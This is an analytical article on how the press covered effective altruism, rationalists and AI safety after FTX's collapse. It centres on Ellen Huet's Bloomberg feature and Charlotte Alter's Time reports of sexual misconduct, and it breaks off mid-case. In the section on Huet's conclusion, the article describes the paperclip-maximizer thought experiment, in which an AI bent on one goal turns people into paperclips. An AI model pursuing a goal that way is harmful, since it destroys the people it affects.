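# Ellen Huet's 2023 Bloomberg feature and press coverage of effective altruism and AI safety after FTX

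## Effective altruism, AI safety and the press after the fall of FTX

On 7 March 2023 Bloomberg Businessweek published a feature by Ellen Huet about a San Francisco Bay Area scene where effective altruists, rationalists and AI-safety researchers mix. Long articles on these communities had been appearing since November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX wiped out the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's best-known donor. The first of those articles dealt with Bankman-Fried and the people who had taken his money. Huet's feature and Charlotte Alter's investigation for Time magazine, published a month earlier, dealt largely with allegations of sexual misconduct.

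### Three communities and where they meet

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun around 2010, that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Much of it goes back to a 1972 paper in which the philosopher Peter Singer argued that failing to help people dying far away is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, built organisations on this idea. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023), Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income, started in 2009; the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill founded with Ben Todd, in 2011; and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2012. CEA runs the movement's conferences and its online discussion board, the EA Forum, and supports local groups. Its community health team receives complaints about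 conduct and can bar people from CEA events.

The rationalists are a separate community that formed around the website LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. They share an interest in reasoning better by noticing their own biases and putting probabilities on their beliefs. They worried about artificial intelligence long before most effective altruists did. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation in Berkeley. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, taught reasoning workshops.

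AI safety is a field of research and advocacy meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. A person can enter the field without joining either community. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay reposted on the EA Forum, describes former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety.

In the Bay Area the distinctions blur because the same people meet in several roles. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA causes, has also funded a good deal of AI-safety work. Its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Many members live in shared homes called group houses, where residents belong to the same community and often host its events. A researcher's landlord, grant adviser and party host may all know one another or be the same person. Former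 members told McBain of a bubble in which people worked together, slept together and saw the same EA therapists, while donors, executives, trustees and grantees were often old friends. Some of these sources asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals.

### From malaria nets to AI risk

Early EA focused mostly on poverty and health. It compared charities by what a given sum achieved, often in quality-adjusted life years, a unit from health economics in which a year of perfect health counts as 1 and a year with an illness as a fraction. Mosquito nets and deworming pills did very well by that measure.

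The same habit of multiplying led some effective altruists to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, partly by preventing extinction, is a key moral priority. The case for it rests heavily on the number of people who might yet live. McBain reports that a 2021 paper of MacAskill's took 10<sup>24</sup> future people as a reasonable estimate. It then calculated that spending $100 on preparing for pandemics would add 200 million future lives in expectation, while giving $100 to a malaria charity would save 0.025 lives. To produce that ratio of eight billion to one, the pandemic spending need only lower the probability of extinction by about two parts in ten quadrillion, a change nobody could measure. For this reason, the computer scientist Vaden Masrani objected that the figures were made up, and he added that such reasoning could be used to reject any charitable cause.

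Many effective altruists came to think that advanced AI was the most pressing extinction risk. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, in 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area and 80,000 Hours declared existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem. Huet reported that Open Philanthropy gave $2 million to longtermist causes in 2015 and over $100 million six years later, and that Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund, was meant to give another $100 million a year. McBain gave a higher figure for the fund, a pledge of "up to $1bn" in its first year, and by June 2022, four months after its launch, the fund claimed to have spent $132 million.

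Effective altruism's shift towards longtermism is easy to overstate. In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, the philosophers Táíwò and Stein contrasted the $80 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI risk research in 2021 with the $30 million it gave to the Against Malaria Foundation. This compares an entire field with a single charity, and they acknowledged that another issue received more than AI did. An Economist analysis cited by McBain found that 40 per cent of EA funding was going to longtermist causes by 2022. Most of the money still went to other causes, but the longtermist share was growing, and Bankman-Fried was responsible for a large part of that growth.

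### The collapse

Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met MacAskill, who suggested "earning to give", which means taking a lucrative job and donating the proceeds. Bankman-Fried went into finance, worked for a time at CEA, and then founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and later FTX. His fortune peaked at about $26 billion, and he promised to give away nearly all of it. MacAskill sat on the Future Fund's advisory board. By June 2022 the fund had granted $36.5 million to organisations under Effective Ventures, a British umbrella charity whose board of trustees MacAskill chaired.

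In November 2022 the trade outlet CoinDesk published a balance sheet that seemed to show that Alameda relied heavily on a token FTX had issued. The business collapsed within the month (Fortune, 2024), and Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried in December. FTX had been passing its customers' deposits to Alameda, which spent them on investments, property and political donations. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

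A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. He appealed, arguing that the judge had excluded evidence helpful to the defence. The appeals court rejected that argument in June 2026, Neumeister (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. He has since asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

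None of this was settled when the first articles about EA appeared. Their writers knew that the money was gone and that prosecutors were interested, but they still had to work out what, if anything, a philanthropic movement had to do with it.

### The first wave of coverage

EA had critics before FTX collapsed, but the collapse gave them a much larger audience. On 17 October 2022, a few weeks before the collapse, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) noted long-standing complaints that the movement was a kind of Western saviourism and preferred abstract mathematics to structural problems. It added that these complaints were growing along with EA's wealth.

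The New Republic was among the quickest to respond, publishing *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* within days of FTX's fall. MacAskill had just issued his first statement, writing that any FTX executives who had deceived customers had not acted on the principles of effective altruism. The article argued that the philosophy avoids any subject likely to offend billionaires, above all inequality. As evidence, it gave a count of EA Forum posts, with five on economic inequality, 39 on blockchain technology and 205 on the welfare of wild animals. It also noted that Bankman-Fried, while promising to give away almost everything he made, had warned that a proposed tax on billionaires could do great damage to innovation.

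A count of forum posts is weak evidence, since a movement that sends money to the world's poorest people is addressing inequality whether or not it uses the word. The article also concedes that rich donors to other causes are no keener to fund work on labour unions. Its better point is that the movement depended on two billionaires, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, for most of its money and had just lost Bankman-Fried. The Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan had already made the complaint about quietism in 2015, when she wrote that EA tries to understand power only to align itself with it.

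Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, published on 30 November 2022, extended the criticism to AI. It argued that EA now drove the field's research agenda and had started a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. The funding record gives this some support. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, and Bankman-Fried was among the largest funders of Anthropic, a rival company that promises safer AI. The fall of FTX could not settle the dispute over whether those investments sped up the race or put more cautious people into one that was coming anyway. The article also mattered to AI-safety researchers because it used a scandal about a crypto exchange as a reason to distrust their work.

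Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who knew the movement's leaders and had profiled MacAskill for the New Yorker that August, did the most detailed reporting of these months. In *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* (2022), an essay published in the same magazine around the start of December, he argued that EA's leaders could not have known FTX would collapse but had every incentive to ignore warnings. Several had reached people in the movement.

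The oldest warnings about Bankman-Fried dated from 2018, when most of Alameda's original staff, themselves effective altruists, left. One told Lewis-Kraus that they had warned others in EA at the time that Bankman-Fried was not an ethical person. Another effective altruist wrote on the forum that they had sent emails with similar warnings, though based on rumours that could not be confirmed. Bankman-Fried attributed the departures to personal disputes and low productivity. The most recent warning came in July 2022, in a private Slack channel for senior figures. A member passed on a remark by a government official who claimed to have been investigating Bankman-Fried, and cautioned that Bankman-Fried's reputation might get "much, much worse". Someone on the channel recalled very little response. The next day, in a discussion of whether to invite Barack Obama to a conference, MacAskill suggested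 Bankman-Fried as a moderator.

MacAskill told Lewis-Kraus that he did not recall seeing the warning and had no clue about any fraud. The Slack message is weaker evidence than it first appears because it was hearsay, Lewis-Kraus could not confirm that any federal investigation existed in July, and hardly anyone on the channel could have checked. It was also framed as a public-relations problem. It does show that a warning reached the leaders' own forum, and according to one participant, they did little about it.

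The essay's other example, which required no inside knowledge, was a story leaders had repeated about Bankman-Fried driving an old Toyota Corolla and living with nine roommates. Both details were true, but the home they shared was a $40 million penthouse in the Bahamas. A senior member of the community called the story "something adjacent to a lie". MacAskill replied that he had given his honest impression, which was that Bankman-Fried did not live very extravagantly for someone so wealthy.

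Lewis-Kraus also considered the philosophical charge that a movement which judges acts by their results might license fraud in a good cause. MacAskill answered that EA writing nowhere says the ends justify the means. Lewis-Kraus thought this was true but incomplete, and saw an unresolved tension between doing the most good possible and behaving like an ordinary decent person. His main complaint was that EA's leaders, who thought themselves unusually discerning, had behaved only about as well as the venture capitalists who also backed FTX.

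Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student at Oxford, blamed institutions. She had been a critic for some time, and the first wave of coverage relied heavily on her. The New Republic and the New Yorker both quoted her, and *The good delusion* (2022), a long feature of 15 November, opened with her story. In her own essay for Vox at the end of January, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she rejected the view that longtermism or utilitarianism was the root cause. She argued that anyone can misjudge a donor, and that EA was at fault for having built nothing that would help it survive such a mistake.

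She had tried to change this in February 2022, when she spent an hour in MacAskill's office proposing incentives for whistleblowers, reports of conflicts of interest, less reliance on EA donors and democratic control over grants, but nothing came of it. She had also written a paper with Luke Kemp of Cambridge that was critical of the field of existential risk, and some effective altruists urged them not to publish it for fear of losing donations.

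Cremer's most striking document was a draft leaked to her from CEA in 2019. It described a system for scoring people who attended EA conferences, called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Attendees earned points for intelligence only if their IQ was above 120. Those who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, and those who worked for EA organisations or on AI scored highest. The person behind it told her that CEA had dropped the idea. The draft is therefore poor evidence of how CEA treated anyone, but it is hard to dismiss as a sign of what some of its leaders valued by then.

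She wrote that whistleblower incentives and democratic grant-making would probably have reduced EA's exposure to Bankman-Fried. Former Alameda staff had tried to warn people in 2018, and it is plausible that a formal channel would have carried their warnings further. She also granted that Enron had thorough conflict-of-interest reporting and evaded it. On the EA Forum, where Griffes (2023) posted a link to the essay, one commenter found "very legitimate concerns" in it but regretted a few potshots. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) also called for much stronger guardrails, and disclosed that Vox's Future Perfect section had accepted a $200,000 grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation in August 2022.

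By then coverage had begun to move beyond FTX. In January 2023 a 1997 email resurfaced in which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work on the far future had shaped longtermism, used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised, called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views then or now. The email had nothing to do with FTX, but reporters were already watching the effective altruism movement.

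Lewis-Kraus writes that MacAskill had been preoccupied for some time with the chance of a "PR disaster" among the leadership, like the dispute over sexual conduct that had split the New Atheists a decade earlier. In early February, days after Cremer's essay appeared, Time published Alter's report on women who alleged sexual harassment and abuse within EA. After asking what the movement's leaders knew about a donor, reporters began asking how its members treated one another.

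## What Ellen Huet reported and how it was disputed

Ellen Huet joined Bloomberg in 2015 and writes features about Silicon Valley. *Selected Writing* lists her pieces on WeWork shortly before it collapsed, on the juicer company Juicero, and on OneTaste, a San Francisco business that sold classes in "orgasmic meditation". Her 2018 investigation of OneTaste described allegations of coercion and abusive labour practices, and in 2025 federal prosecutors won convictions of two of its leaders for forced-labour conspiracy. Before her 2023 feature, she had already reported on a close-knit group in which work, sex and belief were intertwined.

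In her March 2023 feature, *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*, Huet argued that fear of an AI catastrophe gave people in the Bay Area scene a sense of mission, which raised the standing of whoever seemed important to it and led other members to excuse the harm those people did. She cited named witnesses for the sense of mission and the deference, but relied more on anonymous accounts for the excusing of harm, with one well-documented exception.

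### Mission and deference

Qiaochu Yuan began spending time with the rationalists in 2013, while he was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. Once he took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years, he dropped out, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from friends who had not devoted their lives to the problem. He told Huet that members felt "cosmically significant". He thought people would do all sorts of crazy things if someone convinced them that it would help prevent the end of the world.

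Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of CEA, said she had never understood how anyone could tell whether their work was making AI safer. When high-status people called AI risk vital, she said, others deferred, because agreeing put them "in the cool kids group" and doubting suggested that they were not clever enough. She has since become disillusioned with EA, which may affect how she remembers this, but few people were better placed to see opinion shift.

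An anonymous former member told Huet that anyone "smart enough or quantitative enough" felt pressure to drop everything for AI safety. On the EA Forum, someone from a large AI-safety hub confirmed the pressure and said they had resisted it while working on other causes, but remembered the conversations as respectful. This person thought much of the pressure came from having colleagues who all worked on AI. This account is milder than Huet's, though people can defer to a consensus without anyone bullying them into it.

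### Jessica Taylor's breakdown

Huet's most alarming example of how the mission could affect a believer was Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break in which she believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. Huet reported that Taylor spent three weeks in hospital, but Taylor (2021) wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she spent one to two weeks in hospital and two more in a halfway house.

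Huet noted that Taylor had taken psychedelics for therapeutic reasons and that she also blamed her job. Taylor gives a longer and more complicated explanation in a follow-up essay, *Occupational Infohazards*. She writes that MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy, including the unlikely case in which someone causes an AI to torture astronomical numbers of people. MIRI had also become secretive. Managers told researchers not to ask one another about their projects, and people warned Taylor that even a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive could bring it closer. After more than a year of hearing that small acts might destroy the world, she came to believe that her own acts had destroyed it.

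Taylor thought the main problem was frightening ideas combined with a ban on discussing them. She also listed novels and essays about hell and evil, lost sleep, and friends who talked about "breaking" people to make them face what they were avoiding. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex is popular with rationalists, had attributed her breakdown mainly to one man in her circle. Taylor replied that this man accounted for a small part of it, and that she was trying "to trace causality, not blame".

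Huet wrote that the case "wasn't an isolated incident", and reported similar episodes among people Taylor knew, two of whom died by suicide. Taylor counted at least three other people in the immediate circle of MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric institutions. Nobody has said how large that circle was, so it's unclear whether four people, including Taylor, is a high number. Taylor cautioned that some of the people involved had never worked for either organisation, which makes it hard to judge how responsible the organisations were. Her story is good evidence that the ideas, in that setting, could hurt someone who believed them, but it has little bearing on whether members excused abuse.

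### CFAR and Brent Dill

Huet's best-documented case on that question is CFAR's treatment of Brent Dill, a rationalist who had volunteered and worked for it. In 2018, two former partners accused him of abuse. Both had been 19, about half his age. They said he had used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sadomasochistic scenarios. Dill did not respond to Huet's requests for comment. In *Brent Dill*, Defender (2026), a pseudonymous associate, insists without much evidence that Dill did nothing wrong.

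One former partner had complained in January 2018 to CFAR's Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel of three volunteers, one of whom was on CFAR's staff. In April the panel advised against a ban, and CFAR's leaders followed the advice. The allegations became public that September in three posts on Medium. The panel then sent some people in the community an email about its investigation that named the accuser. CFAR responded by provisionally barring Dill and disbanding the panel. It also apologised for the breach of confidence and for giving the volunteers too little support.

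In a much fuller account published the following March, CFAR called the allegations credible, said it believed Dill had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners, and described its original response as "terribly inadequate".

Huet quoted a passage that supports her argument well, from a summary in which the panel described Dill as "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy" and said that others should see him as an ally. The panel already had most of what later appeared in the first Medium post. It therefore seems to have counted Dill's value to the cause in his favour while considering a complaint of abuse.

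The panel, citing privacy, never told CFAR's leaders that the complaint concerned abuse. They later conceded that the panel's report read like a "pro-Brent press release" and should have worried them anyway. They blamed weak procedures, inattention to safety and Dill's skill at manipulating staff. An organisation in trouble would rather admit to bad procedures than to bad values, but CFAR's account includes details it could easily have left out. In 2017, for example, CFAR let Dill help at a programme for high-school students although many of its staff found him manipulative. He invited one student, a minor, to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival. Other staff stepped in, and the student did not go and later reported no harm. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but did not bar him from its other events.

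### The women's accounts

Huet interviewed eight women from different levels of the community. Five said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them, and some of the five spoke anonymously because they feared retribution. Two women in the feature, Sonia Joseph and Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, had also given accounts to Time, so the two investigations are not fully independent.

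One anonymous woman said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her. She said she lost job offers and speaking engagements after she confronted him. Others told her that allegations of misconduct harmed the advancement of AI safety, and one person suggested that she kill herself. Rochelle Shen, a startup founder who used to run a group house, said a mediator in another case had urged her to think about the man's career and "the consequences for the community".

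The anonymous woman's account is the feature's most direct evidence that people excused abuse for the sake of preventing an AI catastrophe, but it is also among the hardest to check. The mediator's words to Shen are easier to believe, though a mediator in any small professional community might have said the same.

Angela Pang's case fits the argument less well, because nobody in her account weighed the accused man's usefulness against what he had done. She said that he, a member of the community, had assaulted her, at first admitted doing wrong, and later denied it. "Everyone believed me," she told Huet, but belief was not enough. After the feature came out, she wrote on the EA Forum that Julia Wise of CEA's community health team had treated her "extremely respectfully". Wise had wanted to ban the man, while Pang had hoped for options other than a ban. Pang said her complaint was much more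 with the culture and certain parts of the rationalist community than with CEA.

### The paperclip maximizer

Huet ended with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that AI-safety researchers use to explain their fears. In it, an extremely capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, without any malice. Huet wrote that few researchers could see how their own subculture was "mimicking that tunnel vision", and concluded that saving the world was their paperclip.

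The comparison does describe the reasoning that the anonymous woman said she had encountered. If human extinction is at stake, an injury to one person can look negligible beside a researcher's possible contribution. An EA Forum commenter argued that this reasoning fails even if only consequences matter, because predatory people are bad for a research community however talented they are, and their conduct is strong evidence that they were never serious about doing good.

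A commenter on LessWrong made a different criticism, that if abuse is no more common among rationalists than in the population they come from, their beliefs about AI are not needed to explain it. Those beliefs might still explain the excuses people made for it. But Huet had also written that harassment and abuse were "distressingly common" in the scene, and much of the later debate was about whether she had shown this.

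### Missing dates and hidden cases

Critics on both forums complained that Huet gave no dates for most of the incidents, some of them many years old, and did not mention that rationalist groups had already barred some of the men. They thought readers would conclude that these men were still in good standing. The complaint is fair for several of the anecdotes, since a woman deciding in 2023 whether to attend a meetup would want to know when the incidents happened and whether the men had been barred. It is wrong about the two best-documented cases, because Huet dated Taylor's breakdown to 2017 and the complaints against Dill to 2018, and she reported CFAR's apology and its ban.

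The critics also made mistakes. One wrote that no MIRI researcher had suffered a psychotic break in about a decade, but Taylor's case alone disproves this. Others had better grounds to question Huet's statement that Gopalakrishnan's forum post about men who propositioned her at EA meetups was "strongly downvoted".

The most useful reply to the complaint about bans was that the cases outsiders could recognise might not be typical. Women whose communities had supported them could more safely let Bloomberg print identifying details, while women who had faced retaliation had good reason to refuse. The recognisable cases would therefore tend to be the ones that had ended in a ban, and nobody could infer from them how the others had ended. Another commenter added that some anonymous sources might never have told anyone in the community, which would then have had no chance to respond. Bans also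 had limited reach, because there was no system for telling other groups about them. In 2020 an organiser in Israel invited a man to speak at an online meetup without knowing that groups in the Bay Area had barred him.

Some effective altruists objected that the feature was really about rationalists. The Taylor and Dill cases both arose around MIRI and CFAR. One EA Forum commenter, who found the allegations horrifying, thought most of the new ones concerned rationalists and credited Huet with separating the communities more carefully than Time had. But when Huet described how common abuse was, she grouped "rationalists, EAs and AI safety researchers" together. The distinction matters in practice because CEA employed people to receive complaints, while the rationalists had no central body that could do so. The two communities were still connected, as Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million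 in 2019.

The reception on LessWrong became part of the dispute. Many users called the feature old news or a smear, and at one point downvotes had brought the post linking to it down to zero. An AI researcher who said she had experienced abuse in these communities wrote that the response made her want to leave the site. Another woman in the field wrote that she had never experienced anything remotely like what Huet described. Both accounts can be true, since people who abuse others usually choose whom to approach.

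### Was abuse "distressingly common"?

Huet's eight interviews can establish that several women had serious complaints, but not how common such complaints were, because she went looking for women with something to report and nobody knows how many others there were. Defenders of the community cited a 2015 essay by Alexander, which argued that a determined writer can find enough bad behaviour in any large group to fill an article, whether or not the group is worse than average. Their opponents answered that this argument doesn't show that the group is average.

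Several commenters compared the known cases to the tip of an iceberg. Others replied that women underreport assault everywhere, so underreporting should not affect a comparison with other groups unless a larger share of assaults goes unreported in this community. That share might be larger if women keep quiet to protect a cause they think vital or leave before anyone surveys them, or smaller if rationalists are unusually willing to speak their minds.

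One commenter tried to estimate how much harassment to expect from the gender ratio alone. If 1% of men in every community harass women, a group of 1,000 people that is 10% women has 9 harassers and 100 women. An evenly split group of the same size has 5 harassers and 500 women. The table adds a group that is one-third women, which is roughly the proportion in EA according to another commenter. That commenter estimated that the rationalists are at most 10% women.

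| Share of women in a group of 1,000 | Men who harass | Women | Harassers per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 9 |
| One-third | about 7 | 333 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 500 | 1 |

If each harasser targets the same number of women, a woman in the first group faces nine times the risk of a woman in the evenly split one, even though the men in both groups are equally likely to harass. With the ratio reported for EA, the risk only doubles. This arithmetic gives a reason to expect a problem, but it doesn't measure actual harassment, since the men in these communities may be more or less likely to harass than other men. It also complicates Huet's argument, because women in the scene could face far more harassment than women elsewhere even if beliefs about AI played no part.

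Alexander had data from a 2018 survey of his blog's readers. Among women who identified as effective altruists, 18% said that someone had sexually harassed them at work at some point in their lives, compared with 20% of other women. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. Only 99 of the women were effective altruists and 270 were not, so the two-point gap at work has a margin of error of about nine points. The question also covered the women's whole lives, most of which they had spent among people with no connection to EA.

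To get closer to the community itself, Alexander looked at women in California, and the result reversed. The effective altruists among them reported more harassment than the others on many measures. They were also younger and more often bisexual or polyamorous. Adjusting for sexuality and polyamory did not remove the gap, and he did not adjust for age. The subgroup was very small, and he doubted that anyone could conclude anything from the survey either way.

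The argument resumed in 2026 after *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, in which a woman described being harassed by a colleague at CEA. In May, *EA sexual harassment* (Young, 2026) questioned whether EA was worse than comparable communities. CEA's community health team had handled about 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021, of which Young judged that three to six clearly involved sexual misconduct. Dividing these cases by estimates of 4,700 to 10,000 community members gave a yearly rate of 0.03% to 0.13%. The offices that handle sex-discrimination complaints at Harvard, Stanford and MIT received reports at a yearly rate of 0.6% to 2% and opened formal investigations at 0.09% to 0.17%.

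These figures count complaints, and a low count can mean that little happens or that few people report it. Young gave the example of Durham University, which rose to around the top of the British rankings for reported sexual assault after it made reporting easier. A woman who replied to *EA sexual harassment* wrote that men had hit on her at more than half of the roughly ten EA conferences she had attended and, as far as she could recall, at none of about twenty other professional conferences. She had reported none of it to CEA because each incident seemed minor, she wanted to stay on good terms with some of the men, and EA mixed work and social life so thoroughly that she was unsure what the rules were. She also objected that the universities and CEA were not counting the same things.

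Her experience is one person's, and others who replied had found EA better than their previous workplaces. One, who worked in Washington, said groping by tipsy older men was routine at work events there. She said the organisers of an EA-linked event had handled a similar incident far more helpfully than she would have expected in her industry. Neither Alexander's survey nor Young's calculation provides a fair comparison, which would require asking EA members and a similar group outside EA the same questions about incidents in particular settings over a fixed period.

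Some people who replied to Young doubted that the answer mattered. A woman who had organised community events for more than three years wrote that she would rather spend her time making them safer than proving that they were no worse than average. Another commenter thought the rate mattered because women should be warned before they apply for jobs in EA if it is unusually dangerous, but if it is safer than the alternatives, a warning could send them somewhere worse.

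## Charlotte Alter's two investigations in Time

Charlotte Alter's first article came out in TIME on 3 February 2023, a month before Huet's feature. She interviewed more than 30 people in or around EA, including seven women who described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Alter wrote that other parties to the incidents had corroborated the women's accounts, as had people the women told soon afterwards and messages and documents from the time. Such checks can show that a woman told the same story before any journalist contacted her, but they seldom establish what happened in private. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations controlled the best jobs in EA. Several said that the community's response had upset them as much as the misconduct.

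### The house in San Francisco

Alter's most detailed example was a Victorian group house in San Francisco. It had no formal tie to EA, but about a third of the residents were effective altruists and they regularly hosted EA events. A man and a woman ran the house, signing the lease and managing the rent.

In late 2021 the man's ex-girlfriend, who said she had met him at an EA conference, accused him of sexual misconduct. She took her complaint to the female co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her own bed without her consent. The co-leader told other residents and recommended that he step down. According to both women, the residents then turned against her.

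The residents discussed the matter in a shared document that Alter later saw. One asked how to live with someone who had "an X% chance" of having done something horrible. Another replied that 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and that this implied a 27% to 96% probability "that you are living with someone who has done something horrible".

Those figures fit a household with about 31 other people, each with the same independent chance of being an offender: 1 − 0.99<sup>31</sup> is about 0.27, and 1 − 0.9<sup>31</sup> is about 0.96. The arithmetic is right, but it gives the probability that at least one person in a large house is an offender, whereas the residents had to judge one man whom two women had accused. A base rate is only a starting point for that judgment. If a resident started at 5% and thought an accusation was 20 times as likely against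 a guilty man as against an innocent one, the first accusation alone would raise the estimate to about 51%. Someone who suspected a vengeful ex-girlfriend would choose a smaller multiplier, but the reply in the document gave the accusations no weight.

An effective altruist in the house suggested a mediator, a product manager known locally for handling such disputes. She held two or three sessions by video. The female co-leader recalled the mediator saying that the worst possible outcome was the destruction of the man's career, and that they should never go to the police. The ex-girlfriend also had the impression that the mediator was urging her not to report him. Both women did file reports, which the San Francisco police confirmed, but the police did not say what they had done about them. The mediator recommended that both leaders step down, but only the man did.

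He denied both allegations. He told Alter that his ex-girlfriend had never accused him of anything in their four years together and had done so only months after a messy breakup. He said he had "cuddled a lot" with the co-leader, and accused her of using the allegations to keep control of the house. The mediator said that Alter's sources had misrepresented her words and that she believed all of the women. She said she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatise people. She had wanted the co-leader to resign because others accused the co-leader of exploiting the allegations to seize power. She conceded that she had not handled these situations perfectly.

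In another dispute, the mediator was romantically involved with the accused man when she recommended that he see a coach about consent. She confirmed this, but said she had not considered it an official mediation.

### What Alter and Huet each blamed

Sonia Joseph, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Rochelle Shen spoke to both Alter and Huet, and Joseph described what is almost certainly the same dinner to each. In both accounts she was 22, the man was about 40, and he defended sex between adults and the young as a way of passing on knowledge. Alter described him as a prominent man in AI with a connection to EA, while Huet called him a startup founder in the rationalist sphere. In Alter's account he spoke of "very young women", and in Huet's of a 12-year-old girl. Only Huet reported that he followed Joseph home, insisted on staying and slept on her living-room floor, and that she felt unsafe until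 he left. Alter's article, but not Huet's, reported that Joseph had told her roommate, who confirmed the conversation, and that another woman accused the same man of attempting a sexual act while she was asleep.

These versions are compatible, since a man can found a company, work in AI and know people in both communities. But each reporter gave him the affiliation that suited her subject, so someone who read both articles could easily count him as two different people.

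Alter's sources criticized EA for being mostly male, for mixing work and friendship, and for its sexual culture. Gopalakrishnan said that men at informal EA gatherings had tried three times in one year to recruit her into polyamorous groups, and had shamed or pressured her when she declined. After she wrote about this on the EA Forum, one person called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people. Nobody had good data on how common polyamory was, though one former EA data scientist guessed 30%. Alter acknowledged that many women were enthusiastic about it, but her sources objected that some of the men doing the recruiting also controlled people's careers.

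Huet reported the same complaint about polyamory, but gave more weight to the belief that AI might soon kill everyone. Joseph's testimony supports both explanations. She told Alter about a "white knight savior complex" in EA, and told Huet that when she asked about stories of misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed it as trivial next to an AI apocalypse. Her account of the San Francisco house fits Alter's explanation better, because in it people argued about a man's career and who would run the house, and nobody mentioned saving the world. CFAR's handling of Brent Dill is stronger evidence for Huet's explanation, since the panel had praised his commitment to the organisation's goals.

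A woman who had spoken to Alter, and who later wrote on the EA Forum under the name Lucretia, thought her experience was better described as that of a "woman in AI" than a "woman in EA". She blamed the gap in money and power between established AI researchers and the young women trying to join them, in a social scene that nobody policed. She rejected the idea that Alter had set out to attack EA, and said that talking to her had felt more welcoming than the forum. Her one reservation was that Alter had named the mediator but none of the accused men, whom she left unnamed because women feared retaliation. Lucretia thought this had made the mediator a "fall guy" for people with more power.

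### How far CEA's authority reached

Julia Wise told Alter that she had received about 20 complaints a year in her seven years at CEA, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations. Since EA has no membership list, she could not say how this compared with society at large. Some of the accused had attended only one event years earlier, and she asked how anyone could tell "what is a community problem versus what is a Bay Area problem".

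Alter also quoted an August 2022 forum post in which Wise described weighing the harm to an accused man if a complaint was wrong against the harm to others if it was right. Wise preferred to impose restrictions as privately as possible, since that seemed to limit both harms. But a woman who meets the man at a house party then has no way of knowing about the restriction.

The community health team replied on the EA Forum that the article did not accurately convey how it dealt with such behaviour. It had learned of the accusation at the San Francisco house about a year before, had offered the accuser help, and had decided not to admit the man to CEA's events again. Another of the men appeared to be someone it had barred for almost five years. As with Huet's feature, readers would not have learned about the bans from the article. But the team had known nothing of two accounts in which older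 men had drawn undergraduates into polyamorous relationships.

Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who considers herself part of EA, thought the movement's looseness was the central problem. In Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), she pointed out that anyone can call a gathering an "EA party", and that an employee can go to human resources and a conference guest can go to the organisers, but a woman harassed over dinner has nobody to tell. Taking part in amateur investigations of misconduct in other communities had convinced her that most people, herself included, lack the skills to both protect victims and find out the truth. She considered giving CEA a much larger role, but doubted that it had the resources and worried that people would be less careful if they believed someone was protecting them.

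### Owen Cotton-Barratt

Piper's explanation fits the San Francisco house but not another case in the same article, in which CEA had known about the complaint for two years. A woman told Alter that an influential figure in EA had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview and stay at his home. She said that when she arrived, he told her he had "needed to masturbate before seeing me".

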